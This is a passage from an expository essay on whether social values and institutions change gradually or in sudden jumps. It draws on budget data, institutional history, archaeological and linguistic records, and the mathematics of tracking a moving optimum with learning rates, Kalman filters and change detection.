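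Cavalieri then examined which institutions were associated with extreme changes, and the results fit the friction theory poorly. Where the second chamber of parliament was stronger, both ordinary changes and rare large ones were smaller. The theory predicts smaller ordinary changes but larger rare ones, because a strong second chamber adds an obstacle. With each step up a three-point scale of second-chamber strength, the range covering the middle half of changes narrowed by about 1.5 percentage points (18 per cent), and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile narrowed by about 8.3 points (24 per cent). Only 6.7 per cent of the observations came from systems with a strong second chamber, about as many as two countries would supply, so this result could reflect something else about those countries.

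Liberal democracies also had fewer extreme changes than less democratic regimes, despite their many checks on power. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, found a modest fall in budget kurtosis after Brazil became a democracy. They attribute the fall partly to a democracy's greater capacity to process information. Large increases were also smaller under strict fiscal rules, which the European Union promotes and monitors. Cavalieri suggests that constant review by several institutions helps governments adjust in moderate steps.

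These findings suggest that "friction" covers two different effects. An additional veto makes it harder to act, which lets a gap grow, but another body reviewing the budget may notice the gap sooner. In the town council example, noticing the gap sooner resembles lowering the threshold, which produces smaller and more frequent reforms.

Outside shocks did not reliably produce jumps either. During the euro crisis, cuts were deeper and increases smaller across the whole range of budget changes. The pandemic had a detectable effect only at the 5th percentile, where cuts were milder. The large recovery funds do not show up, and Cavalieri suggests that governments may have spent them outside the ordinary budget or spread them over several years. *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues, 2019), a study of social, environmental and morality policy, linked economic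 crises to more incremental change.

In their introduction to a collection of studies on crises, Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2025) reject the assumption that a crisis automatically leads to new policy. A crisis can also strengthen inertia or produce a symbolic response. Some of the disagreement over the effects of crises may be about words, since Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) found persistent ambiguity in how researchers describe the relationship between crisis and policy change.

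### Other explanations for the extremes

Heavy tails are weak evidence of friction if something else could have produced them. Jones and colleagues themselves point to cascades, in which one decision sets off others, as when lobbyists copy each other or one programme's budget affects the next. A cascade can happen without a long build-up of pressure. Pooling data from calm and volatile programmes also creates heavy tails. This cannot explain the kurtosis of 59.6 for total federal spending, which is a single series, but that series could have heavy tails because it combines wars with a long peace between them.

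*Punctuated Equilibrium or Incrementalism in Policymaking* points out that heavy-tailed policy changes are evidence of punctuation only if demands on government follow a normal curve. The usual reasons for expecting a normal curve depend on the spread of those demands also staying constant over time. According to *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes*, PoliSciData's summary of the paper, the spread of answers to opinion questions varies between periods. A government that faithfully turned every demand into policy could then produce heavy tails without any friction. The low kurtosis of election results partly answers this objection, but a vote for a candidate is a crude measure of what people want from a particular programme.

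The shape of the distribution of budget changes might help identify the mechanism behind them, because different mechanisms predict different curves. In the early 1980s the political scientist John Padgett showed that simple incremental budgeting should give a normal curve. If officials instead try one option after another until they find one that meets their constraints, both increases and cuts should follow a power law. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, retested 204 yearly changes in US federal spending. A power law was compatible with the data, but it did not fit significantly better than three other curves, including an ordinary exponential. Only 60 of the changes were large enough to use in the comparison. Two centuries of budgets are therefore too short a record to identify the mechanism this way.

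All these measures also ignore the order of events. *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* proposes a more intuitive measure, the Gini coefficient used in studies of inequality, which shows how unequally change is distributed across years. It is about 0.41 for the sizes of the yearly steps in process A and 0.98 in process B. But shuffling the years would change neither the Gini coefficient nor kurtosis. An emergency fund that doubles one year and halves the next contributes two extreme changes, although it ends up at its original size. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public* acknowledges that the method removes history altogether.

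In a 2024 study of 60 categories of US spending between 1947 and 2014, Segal and Baumgartner grouped yearly changes into trending series, which kept some information about their order. Almost 65 per cent of changes belonged to series of four years or more. If rises and cuts were equally likely and each year's change were independent of the last, only about 31 per cent of years would fall into runs that long. If changes were still independent but rises were twice as likely as cuts, the figure would be 43 per cent.

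Much budget change therefore comes in sustained trends, which would not show in a chart of separate years. But 21 per cent of the growing series accounted for 80 per cent of all growth, and kurtosis was high in both long and short series. Segal and Baumgartner conclude that their findings are consistent with punctuated equilibrium. The findings are also consistent with a milder version, in which the rare large changes take several years.

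### The case for gradual change

Punctuation theory grew out of a dispute with an older account of government. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials "muddle through" because they cannot foresee all the consequences of a reform. They compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy, choose one, and correct it later. Small steps also make agreement easier, because people with different values may support the same modest change for different reasons.

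Twenty years later, Lindblom argued that a quick succession of small steps could transform policy sooner than a rare large reform. A programme that grows by 5 per cent a year doubles in about fifteen years, even though no single year's increase stands out.

The economist Douglass North defended gradualism on other grounds. In a 1990 book on institutions, he distinguished formal rules, such as constitutions, from informal constraints, such as customs and codes of conduct. A revolution can replace the formal rules overnight, but the habits that made the old rules work persist and reshape the new ones. North concluded that institutional change is overwhelmingly incremental and even revolutions are seldom as complete as they look. If North is right, laws will usually change more abruptly than the values of the people who live under them.

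In the 2000s Wolfgang Streeck, James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen described how institutions can be transformed without a sudden break. Four of their terms have become standard, and the town's water rules can illustrate each one.

| Form of change | What happens | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | The council abolishes the flat water charge and makes every household pay by the litre |
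| Layering | New rules grow up beside old ones | Old houses keep the flat charge, but every new house gets a meter |
| Drift | The rule stays the same while conditions change its effect | Inflation makes the fine for watering in a drought trivial |
| Conversion | People put an existing rule to a new use | An office that the town created to sell more water starts to ration it |

"Drift" here means that a rule stays the same while conditions around it change. It is safer to call this *institutional drift*, since it is unrelated to a random walk. The US federal minimum wage, for example, stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025 while prices rose by about half, so its purchasing power fell by about a third without any new law. A count of statutes would record this as stasis. It would also miss conversion, which likewise requires no new statute.

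Thelen's 2004 history of German apprenticeship gives a detailed example of gradual institutional change. In 1897 the imperial government gave chambers of artisans the power to regulate training and certify skills. It hoped to strengthen small craftsmen as a conservative counterweight to the socialist labour movement. Large engineering firms also trained workers but could not certify them, so they built their own system alongside the artisans' and won recognition for it in the 1930s. Trade unions were hostile to the training system at first but later wanted to control it, and a 1969 law gave them a formal part in running it.

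An arrangement that conservatives had designed against organised labour now helped to support it. The arrangement had also outlasted the empire, the Weimar Republic, the Nazi dictatorship and two world wars. This is nearly the opposite of what a punctuated model would predict, because the greatest political shocks left the core of the institution intact and much of its change came through layering and conversion.

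### Critical junctures

Scholars of *critical junctures* reply that gradual change usually follows a course set during a much shorter period. A critical juncture is a period of rapid, discontinuous change with lasting effects. Seymour Lipset and Stein Rokkan introduced the idea in 1967, when they traced European party systems to conflicts that followed the Reformation, the building of nation states and the Industrial Revolution. Many of the resulting alignments were still in place in the 1960s, long after the original disputes had faded.

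A year later the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe explained how an effect can outlive its cause. Suppose a conflict over church schools leads Catholics to found a party. The party then builds clubs and newspapers that produce new Catholic voters, who sustain the party. After two generations, this loop keeps the party alive even if nobody remembers the school conflict. The theory thus includes a force that holds the system in place between jumps, which a simple shock process lacks.

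On this view, the German law of 1897 was the decisive event because it created the framework for certified training that later groups fought over. In Britain, where the state created no comparable framework, employers and craft unions fought over apprenticeship itself, and it declined. Thelen makes this comparison too, so the two sides disagree less about the facts than about what to count as change. A historian will find an early turning point followed by long continuity when asking whether Germany kept its apprenticeship system, but a gradual transformation when asking whom the system served.

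Historians can identify a critical juncture only after seeing that its effects lasted, so lists of junctures leave out upheavals that had no lasting effect. The gradualist account largely avoids this problem. A fair test of critical juncture theory would start with wars, revolutions and economic collapses chosen without regard to their consequences, and count how many permanently changed a given institution. It would also have to count lasting changes that happened without an upheaval. Scholars also disagree about how much choice people have at critical junctures. If earlier conditions largely determine the outcome, a juncture is more like a norm that was ready to tip than a shock from outside.

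### What a sudden law records

The passage of a landmark law is a convenient date for a change in values, but the change may have come earlier or later. In the case of Social Security, the law seems to have come late. Presidents, official commissions and members of Congress had pressed for reform throughout the 1940s, so the jump in 1950 does not show that Americans suddenly changed their minds about old age. Nor does it show that their values had changed slowly, because the pressure came from politicians and experts, who may have been responding to wartime inflation or the need for revenue.

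With interracial marriage, by contrast, the law changed before public opinion did. The US Supreme Court struck down all remaining bans in a single day in 1967, but many Americans still supported a ban five years later, and opinion took decades to catch up. The unenforceable ban stayed in Alabama's constitution until 2000, when about 40 per cent of those who voted on its removal wanted to keep it. Dating the change in values by the legal text would give either 1967 or 2000, but opinion did not change suddenly in either year.

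Support for same-sex marriage, by contrast, had been rising long before the Court's 2015 ruling, and the ruling did not reliably change personal attitudes. There is no good evidence in any of these three cases that values changed suddenly when the law did. Three well-known American examples cannot establish a general rule, and two of the changes came from judges, who do not need a majority of voters. But the examples do show that the date of a law is poor evidence of when values changed.

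Budgets are probably an even worse guide to changes in values. Cavalieri cites research on Britain and the United States in which spending hardly responded to the public's priorities. A jump in a budget may reflect a war, a recession or a change in accounting, and even a real change in values would have to compete for money with earlier governments' commitments.

Failed attempts to pass a law are more informative about how values changed than the date it passed. If values changed slowly and the law followed late, there should be years of petitions, defeated bills and narrowing votes before it passes. If values changed suddenly, there should be little organised demand for the reform until shortly before it succeeds. But the number of attempts can change without a similar change in values. The number of Social Security bills fell from 54 in 1941 to 17 in 1943, when the war was competing for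 attention, and the desire for better pensions is unlikely to have fallen as much.

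## Archaeology, language and ten thousand years of societies

Petitions and defeated bills survive from only a few countries and the last few centuries. For most of the past, researchers have to work from the remains of states, tools and languages. These records cover periods of stasis too long for any survey to capture, but they are weaker evidence of what people valued.

### States in steps of a century

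The Seshat databank covers more than 35 regions, such as Upper Egypt and central Italy, for up to 10,000 years. Its contributors have coded over 200 variables for more than 370 *polities*, the independent political units that held these regions. Researchers combine many of the variables into nine characteristics, which cover features such as a society's scale, layers of administration, writing and money. The nine are so closely related that a single score accounts for 77 per cent of their variation, and researchers use this score to measure social complexity.

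In *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, Turchin and Gavrilets (2021) reviewed earlier analyses of these data and concluded that large-scale cultural change consists of "periods of apparent stasis interspersed by rapid change". They think the most important cause of change in whole societies is contact between polities, through war and competition but also exchange and selective imitation.

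Part of the stasis could come from the coding. If coders give a polity one value for its whole duration, three centuries of slow growth will appear as a flat line followed by a step when the next polity begins. The data are also recorded at hundred-year intervals, so a change that took twenty years looks the same as one that took ninety. Fitting models of stasis, trends and random walks to each region's series, as palaeontologists do with fossils, would be a stricter test and give stronger evidence than a review of earlier results.

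Independent checks are scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research that applies mathematical models to history, lists eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat. The growth of cities is a different kind of record. *The Punctuated Equilibrium Macropattern of World System Urbanization* (Harper, 2017) describes 5,000 years of urban growth as stasis interrupted by rapid change.

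The causes of these bursts are hard to sort into external shocks and internal pressure. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, a 2022 test of 17 possible causes, found the best support for rising farm productivity and military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. Cavalry was an external shock to a kingdom facing its first mounted army, but an internal development for Eurasia as a whole. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues make the same point about extinctions, whose causes can count as external or internal depending on the scale.

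One measure can also stay steady while another changes. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) found in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* that Seshat's polities first grew mainly in scale, then improved their information processing and economic systems, and then grew again. A historian who measured only territory and population would see a pause during the second stage.

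### One growth curve for 23 regions

Wand and Hoyer (2024), in *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution*, drew a much smoother picture from the same databank. They rescaled each region's complexity score to run from 0 to 1. The scores of all regions cluster around a low and a high value, with a dip between them, and Wand and Hoyer used the dip as a threshold. They shifted each region's series so that year zero was the century in which it first crossed the threshold, and then fitted one logistic curve to all the series together:

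score = b + a / (1 + exp(−c(t − d)))

Here b is the lower plateau, a + b is the upper one, c sets the steepness and d is the midpoint. The climb from one plateau to the other takes about 2,500 years, or about 4,000 with a looser definition of where the plateaus begin. When Wand and Hoyer timed the climb in each region separately, the average was 2,200 years. They advise readers to treat the 2,500 years as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

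This result conflicts less with punctuation than it seems to. On a chart of ten thousand years, two plateaus joined by a 2,500-year climb look like stasis broken by change. The fit also allows for jumps within the climb. A region's score typically lies 0.11 from the curve, while the curve rises by at most about 0.04 per century on average. A region could therefore stand still for two or three centuries, jump, and still fit as well as most regions do. In every region, Wand and Hoyer found crises in which complexity fell sharply before it recovered, and a logistic curve cannot show such falls.

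The curve is better at describing the past than at forecasting. Wand and Hoyer scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When they fitted it to a random half of the data and predicted the other half, it scored 0.81. That test is easy, because the centuries just before and after a missing one are often in the half used for fitting. When they used earlier centuries to predict the last thousand years or so of each series, it scored 0.30.

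The choice of regions also favours growth. Wand and Hoyer had to leave out 12 of the 35 regions, including all those in Oceania and Australia, because they never crossed the threshold. Many may have had too little time, since their records cover an average of six centuries, compared with 57 centuries for the rest. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* gives broader evidence of a trend. Societies often shrink or simplify, but gains in complexity appear to have been more common than losses, which an unbiased random walk would not produce.

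Wand and Hoyer then repeated the fit on uninterrupted periods only, because they wanted to model steady growth from within. When a more complex empire annexes a region, the region takes on the empire's score at once. To exclude such jumps, they cut each series at its major breaks and kept only the piece that crossed the threshold. They did this once with cultural breaks, such as a new ideology and language, a mass migration or the arrival of iron, and once with breaks in political institutions.

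| | Cut at cultural breaks | Cut at institutional breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the piece kept | 11.7 centuries | 5.9 centuries |
| Longest piece | 38 centuries (Yellow River) | 17 centuries (Susiana and Crete) |
| Fitted curve | About as steep as the full one | Similar shape, but a lower upper plateau |

The similar curves suggest that conquest alone does not explain the 2,500 years. But the cuts remove exactly the events that proponents of punctuated change would cite, so the smoothness of what remains is not evidence against jumps. No region went from low to high complexity within one institutionally continuous period, and Wand and Hoyer infer that a society needs major changes of government to do so. The cultural cuts are a particular problem for studying values because the breaks they remove include the introduction of new ideologies.

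### Bursts from linked inventions

Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, showed that new tools can appear in bursts without a change in climate, the human brain or the population, which are the causes archaeologists often propose. In their model, each person has a small, constant chance of making a *lucky leap*, an invention that owes nothing to existing tools. A leap such as the fishing net makes other inventions useful, like a weight to sink the net, and gives people ideas for similar ones, like a net for catching land animals. People can also combine the new tool with older ones.

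The repertoire grows by one tool at a time if lucky leaps are the only source of new tools, but in bursts if each leap also leads to related tools. In one simulation from their later paper, a population of 20 makes a leap about once every 60 steps, and each leap brings an average of 11 related tools almost at once. If combinations of tools can be combined again, the number of tools can grow exponentially. The same links cause sudden losses, because a society that forgets the net also loses everything that depended on it.

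With constant rates of invention and loss, the repertoire eventually settles around a steady size. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, added rare leaps that change this size. Some of them, such as a better way of farming, let the population grow. Without combinations, the steady number of lucky leaps is

N² × chance of a leap per person / loss rate,

where N is the population. It depends on the square of N because a larger population has more inventors and also forgets each tool less often. A rise of 40 per cent in population therefore nearly doubles the repertoire. Other leaps, such as writing, reduce the loss rate, and halving that rate doubles the repertoire.

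In the model, ordinary leaps produce frequent small bursts, and leaps that change the steady state produce rare large ones. In a population of 20, only one leap in 10,000 raises the population. The wait for such a leap is memoryless, as in Young's model of conventions, even though the cause is internal. However, the model does not rule out an outside cause for any real burst.

Tools accumulate, whereas a new value often displaces an old one. *Epistasis between cultural traits drives paradigm shifts in cultural evolution* (Pascual, Aguirre and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that suits values better. Each person has six yes-or-no traits, which can stand for beliefs, preferences or norms. People mostly copy traits from each other, and do so more readily when the new trait makes their set more consistent. The researchers then slowly changed how well each combination of traits worked.

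When each trait contributed independently, the population changed smoothly. When traits affected one another, even weakly, the population could keep an inferior combination for a long time and then switch abruptly. In one run, five of the six traits reversed after a barely noticeable change in conditions, and undoing that change did not restore the old combination. In the town with the reservoir, a family's green lawn may be tied to its ideas about respectability, property and good neighbours. If so, attitudes to water could stay the same through decades of drying and then change along with those ideas. The model does not establish how strongly real values depend on one another, which is an empirical question.

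### Punctuated evolution as a general theory

Duran-Nebreda and colleagues argue that punctuated evolution occurs in tumours, ecosystems, technologies and human societies. They list stone tools, art, clothing, fire, farming and weapons as frequently discussed examples from human prehistory, and call kinship systems and languages "more intriguing possibilities". Of these, kinship is closest to values because it governs whom people may marry and what relatives owe each other, but it is also one of the examples they offer most tentatively.

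They define punctuated evolution as requiring feedback across several scales. They describe this feedback in detail for some biological cases, such as the evolutionary arms race between hosts and parasites, but for prehistoric culture they mostly list possible drivers, including population growth, changes in the brain, climate, migration and key inventions. These drivers would work in very different ways, yet a climate shock and a chain of linked inventions could leave the same bursts in a record of tools. The resemblance to tumours or trilobites therefore cannot show which driver caused the bursts.

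Punctuation is only one of several patterns in the fossil record, as Jablonski notes, so a general theory has to predict when it occurs. The models of linked traits and linked inventions do this by predicting larger bursts where more depends on a single change.

Measuring the pace of cultural change directly would rely less on analogy. Bentley and O'Brien wrote in 2012 that this pace is rarely constant but that few researchers had measured it directly. Gjesfjeld, Silvestro and colleagues present one way to do so in *A quantitative workflow for modeling diversification in material culture* (2020). They assume that types of object appear and disappear at constant rates, and accept a shift in a rate only if the data strongly support it. This makes them less likely to mistake a chance cluster of inventions for a burst. They applied the method to 3,325 American car models and to 22 pottery traditions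 of Neolithic Europe. The number of pottery traditions fell sharply around 5,000 years ago, but the radiocarbon data also become patchier a few centuries later, so the timing of the decline is somewhat uncertain.

### How spellings and word choices change

Language is closer to social norms than pottery is, because people choose words and spellings partly to match what others expect. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) traced 2,541 changes in Spanish and English through about 5 million texts published between 1800 and 2008. A formal authority, the Royal Spanish Academy, had ordered some of the changes, dictionary publishers such as Noah Webster had promoted others, and no institution had taken sides on the rest.

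Their model follows the share of uses that have the new form, n(t), from year to year:

n(t+1) = c + (1 − c) × [γE + (1 − γ) × n(t)]

A committed share c of writers always uses the new form. Each of the others follows the institution with probability γ and otherwise chooses between the forms in proportion to their current use. E is 1 if the institution backs the new form and ½ if it is neutral. When an institution backs the change, the committed writers always use the old form instead, so the first c drops out.

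The remaining gap shrinks by the same proportion each year, so the time it takes to halve can be calculated from the fitted values.

| Change | Institution behind it | γ | c | Time to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Spanish spellings, such as *cuando* for *quando* | Royal Spanish Academy | 0.2 | 0.006 | 3 years |
| 900 American spellings, such as *center* for *centre* | Dictionary publishers | 0.02 | 0.003 | 30 years |
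| *Sólo* for *solo* ("only") | None | 0.003 | 0.02 | 30 years |
| The ending *-ra* for *-se* in 1,571 Spanish verbs | None | about 0 | 0.005 | 140 years |
| 46 American expressions, such as *garbage* for *rubbish* | None | about 0 | 0.002 | 350 years |

After ten years, a spelling backed by the academy has closed 90 per cent of its gap, while the *-ra* ending has closed only 5 per cent. On a chart of two centuries, the spelling change looks like a jump and the change in the ending looks like a steady trend. The academy's reforms took about as long in 1815 as in 1954, although the later sample contains almost 60 times as many words.

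The academy may still have had less influence than the curve suggests. In the year of a reform, the new spelling already accounted for 42 per cent of uses on average. Either printers reacted within months, or the academy was partly confirming a change that writers had begun. *Sólo* also shows that a change without an official order can happen as fast as one that dictionaries promote, if enough writers are committed to it. The academy admitted *sólo* to its dictionary in 1956, but only after some academics had supported it for years.

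The ending *-ra* rose from about 20 to 80 per cent of uses in two centuries, and in the model a committed share of half a per cent drives the whole change. In Centola's experiment, minorities of up to 21 per cent failed because participants who left the majority lost money. Writers in the model face no such penalty. They copy each form in proportion to its use, a popularity bias of exactly 1, so nothing holds back a rare form and even a tiny committed group eventually wins. Whether a value changes smoothly or tips may therefore depend on how heavily people are penalised for being in the minority.

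Amato and colleagues chose forms that had clearly changed and left out those that seemed to fluctuate at random, so their data cannot show how often norms stay the same. Spelling also has little moral weight, so a writer can obey a language academy without giving anything up. Andrea Baronchelli, who co-wrote the study, argues in *Shaping new norms for AI* that spontaneous norms cover far more of life than regulations do, including ideas of fairness. If he is right, the slow, unregulated changes are probably the better guide to values.

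### Bursts when languages split

Over thousands of years, whole languages divide as species do. Linguists reconstruct their history as a *phylogeny*, a family tree with known languages at the tips and their ancestors at the forks. If words change only gradually, all living languages in a family should have changed by about the same amount since their common ancestor. If splitting itself speeds up change, then

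expected changes = rate × years + burst × number of splits.

Suppose a language changes 20 words every thousand years, plus five more each time its line splits. After 5,000 years, a language whose line has split twice will have changed 110 words, and one whose line has split ten times will have changed 150.

In 2008 Quentin Atkinson and colleagues used this idea to estimate that bursts of change when languages split account for 10 to 33 per cent of the vocabulary differences within the Bantu, Indo-European and Austronesian families. On those figures, most change in vocabulary was gradual. *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life* (2025) estimated gradual and abrupt change separately for each branch while building the tree, and found evidence of bursts in Indo-European languages, in a family of proteins and in the bodies of cephalopods, the group that includes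 squid and octopuses. In cephalopods, 99 per cent of the changes in form coincided with the formation of new species.

One statistical test produced all three results, which supports a general theory better than a list of similar-looking curves would. The mechanisms still differ, and for cultures the study points to *schismogenesis*, in which groups that divide politically then cultivate their differences. A burst on a tree of several thousand years can be slow on the scale of a human life. American spelling is a possible example, since Webster's dictionary appeared 52 years after independence and its spellings took decades more to spread.

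Trees can also mislead because when a language dies without leaving a trace, its split from a surviving relative is missing from the tree, and a burst of change at that split will look like part of the gradual change. Languages also borrow from their neighbours, as English did from French after 1066. According to *Looking forward* (2025), a survey of linguistic theory and methods, researchers have only recently begun to model the parts of language history that don't fit a branching tree.

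If values change the way words do, they should change fastest when a community divides, as when a church splits or a colony becomes independent. The average across both groups might hardly change, because they would be moving away from each other.

### From states and words to values

None of these records measures values directly. An empire can add layers of officials while its subjects keep the same ideas of honour and fairness, and people can turn against slavery without changing their pottery or grammar. A word may spread because of fashion, trade or schooling. Long records are therefore better evidence of how cultures change than of how fast moral values change. Perreault found that measured rates of change fall as the interval over which they are measured grows, so rates from these records are also hard to compare with those from opinion polls.

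Conquest makes the mismatch especially large. When an empire annexes a region, the region's complexity score jumps within a century, but farmers who now pay taxes to a different king may go on raising their children as before. A record of states will then show a jump although people's values barely changed. Such a record can also miss a change in values, because a religious revival could transform a society's values without changing its territory, money or administration.

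Seshat's data on religion come closer to measuring values, and they show how easily missing evidence can mislead. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used the databank to date the arrival of *moralising gods*, who punish people for wronging one another. They concluded that such gods usually appeared after the main rise in social complexity. Critics objected that the analysis had treated a lack of evidence for moralising gods as evidence that people did not believe in them. The researchers retracted the paper in 2021 and later published a revised analysis. Beliefs leave few traces before writing, so one that had spread slowly for a thousand years would seem to appear suddenly when it was first written down.

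## The mathematics of following a moving target

A historian can wait for the whole record before deciding how a value changed. A town council that revises its water rules every year cannot, and neither can a church, a parent or a piece of software that learns what its users want. Each of them is a *tracker*, a system that adjusts itself to follow a moving optimum. The simplest tracker closes the same fraction of the gap at every step:

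V(t) = V(t−1) + w × (E(t) − V(t−1))

The fraction w is the *learning rate*, and the distance left over, E(t) − V(t), is the *lag*.

The two toy processes show how such a tracker performs. Process A drifts a little every year, and process B jumps by 1 about once in fifty years. The yearly steps of both have the same variance, q = 0.02. The figures below for A and B are calculated from the equations, not taken from a published study.

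### Why drift and shocks tie

Each year the optimum's step adds to last year's lag or offsets part of it, and the tracker then closes a fraction w of the result:

lag(t) = (1 − w) × (lag(t−1) + step(t))

Squaring and averaging both sides gives an equation for the mean squared lag, m. The product of lag and step averages zero, because the step is equally likely to go either way whatever the lag. Once m has settled, it has the same value on both sides:

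m = (1 − w)² × (m + q)

m = (1 − w)² q / (1 − (1 − w)²)

With w = 0.1, m is 0.81 × 0.02 / 0.19, or about 0.085, for a typical lag of 0.29. The result is the same for A and B. The lag is a weighted sum of all past steps, with a weight of 0.9 on this year's, 0.81 on last year's and so on. When steps are independent, the variance of this sum depends only on the weights and the variance of each step. Any tracker that gives fixed weights to the past will therefore have the same mean squared lag on both processes.

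The averages are equal even though the histories are very different. The table is for w = 0.1, and its figures for shocks assume that the tracker has caught up before the next jump.

| | Process A (drift) | Process B (shocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared lag | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Median lag, ignoring direction | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Years with a lag above 0.3 | 30% | 20% |
| Years with a lag above 0.5 | 9% | 11% |
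| Years with a lag above 0.85 | 0.4% | 2% |

The tracker is nearly always somewhat wrong under drift, whereas under shocks it is almost exactly right for decades and then badly wrong for several years. If utility is exp(−2 × lag²), the tracker's *recovery time*, the time it takes to regain 90 per cent of full utility after a jump, is 14 years.

### Utility that levels off, and limits

The tie holds only if harm grows with the square of the lag. The utility curve is steepest at a lag of 0.5, and beyond that point each further increase in lag does less harm. This favours the process that concentrates its errors in a few bad years.

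Under process A the lag follows a normal curve, and average utility is 1/√(1 + 4m), or 0.86. Under process B a jump reduces utility by 80 per cent in the first year, 73 per cent in the second and less each year after that, for a total loss of 5.8 years' utility. With one jump every fifty years, the average loss is 5.8/50, so average utility is 0.88. Counting jumps that arrive before the tracker has recovered would raise average utility slightly, because overlapping losses cannot exceed all of a person's utility.

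The two-point difference is small, and it reverses if large errors do disproportionate harm. If harm grew with the fourth power of the lag, average harm would be 0.022 under drift and 0.058 under shocks.

A fixed limit can make the difference much larger. Suppose the town's reservoir fails permanently if any year ends with attitudes more than 0.85 from the optimum, and that the town starts at the optimum with w = 0.1. Under process B, the first jump leaves a lag of 0.9, so the reservoir fails. Since 36 per cent of fifty-year periods contain no jump, the chance of failure within fifty years is 64 per cent. Under process A, a lag above 0.85 occurs in about one year in 280, so the chance of failure within fifty years is below 18 per cent.

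With a limit of 0.3, drift becomes the greater danger. It will almost certainly carry the town past the limit within fifty years, while the chance of ruin under shocks is still 64 per cent. Shocks are therefore the greater danger only if ordinary drift is unlikely to reach the limit.

The town could survive a single jump under the looser limit by raising its learning rate above 0.15, since the lag at the end of the first year would then be less than 0.85. If it could observe the optimum perfectly, it might as well set w to 1 and have no lag. In practice, faster learning also makes the town react more to errors in its observations.

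### Noisy observations and the Kalman filter

Suppose the council sees the optimum only through a yearly estimate with an independent error of variance r. The tracker now moves towards the estimate, so a fraction w of each error enters its position:

m = ((1 − w)² q + w² r) / (1 − (1 − w)²)

The table shows the result for r = 0.5.

| Learning rate | Squared lag from movement | Squared lag from noise | Total |
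|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.013 | 0.198 |
| 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.026 | 0.112 |
| 0.18 | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.091 |
| 0.30 | 0.019 | 0.088 | 0.107 |
| 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.167 | 0.173 |

The best constant rate is about 0.18, again for both processes. The *Kalman filter*, a method that engineers have used since the 1960s to follow aircraft and spacecraft, arrives at this rate by keeping a running measure of its own uncertainty. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, give its equations in a simple form. If u is the variance of the current estimate's error, then

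learning rate = (u + q) / (u + q + r)

new u = (1 − learning rate) × (u + q)

The rate rises when the target moves more, because old information goes out of date sooner, and falls when there is more noise, because each new observation is less informative. A council that starts out very unsure, with u = 1, should use a rate of 0.67 in the first year, 0.42 in the second and 0.23 in the fifth. The rate then settles at 0.18. Only the ratios between the variances matter, as *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* notes for a model of this type, so doubling both q and r would leave the long-run rate unchanged.

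When the noise is normally distributed, no tracker has a lower mean squared lag on process A than the Kalman filter. On process B, the filter is only the best of the trackers that give fixed weights to past observations. Its learning rate does not depend on the observations, so the council could calculate every rate before the first survey. If the optimum jumped, the rate would stay at 0.18, however surprising the next survey was.

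### Detecting a jump

Under shocks, a tracker can instead hold still until it has good evidence of a jump and then move all the way. Statisticians call this *change-point detection*. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the standard methods. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For each observation x it computes

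evidence = ln(probability of x after a jump / probability of x before it)

The method adds up the evidence, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The evidence is negative on average before a jump, which keeps the total near zero, and positive on average afterwards, which makes the total climb.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with 500 observations around 0, followed by observations around 0.1, all with a standard deviation of 1. The shift is invisible to the eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected it after 60 observations. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

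If false alarms are rare, the shortest average delay that any method can guarantee is about

delay = ln(average time between false alarms) / D

where D is the average evidence per observation after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as a race to collect a fixed amount of evidence at D units per observation. It applies the formula to the moment at which a language model starts to make things up. Each token, or piece of text, provides about 3.5 units, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens the shortest possible delay is about 1.3 tokens.

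A town with yearly surveys has to wait longer. If the noise is normally distributed, each survey provides D = jump² / (2r) units of evidence, which is one unit for a jump of 1 and r = 0.5. If the council accepts one false alarm in 500 years, the delay is ln 500, or about six years. For a jump half as large, the delay would be about 25 years, because halving the jump cuts the evidence from each survey to a quarter.

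Waiting for an alarm does worse than the constant rate of 0.18 on process B at this noise level. A lag of 1 for six years in every fifty gives a mean squared lag of 0.12, compared with 0.091 for the Kalman filter. A lower threshold would shorten the delay, but each false alarm would send the council to the wrong place for several years.

With more accurate surveys, detecting jumps works much better than updating at a constant rate. If r is 0.05, each survey provides ten units of evidence, and about four jumps in five trigger an alarm in the year they happen. A detector designed for jumps of size 1 then has a mean squared lag of about 0.004, while the best constant rate, 0.46, gives 0.023. Knowing that values change in jumps therefore helps most when the jumps are large compared with the observation errors.

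### What tracking costs

Surveys, meetings and reforms take money and attention. We can estimate the benefit of tracking by comparing a town that follows the optimum at w = 0.1, with perfect observation, to one that never adjusts. Both start at the optimum.

| Average utility over fifty years | Process A (drift) | Process B (shocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Never adjusts | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Tracks at w = 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
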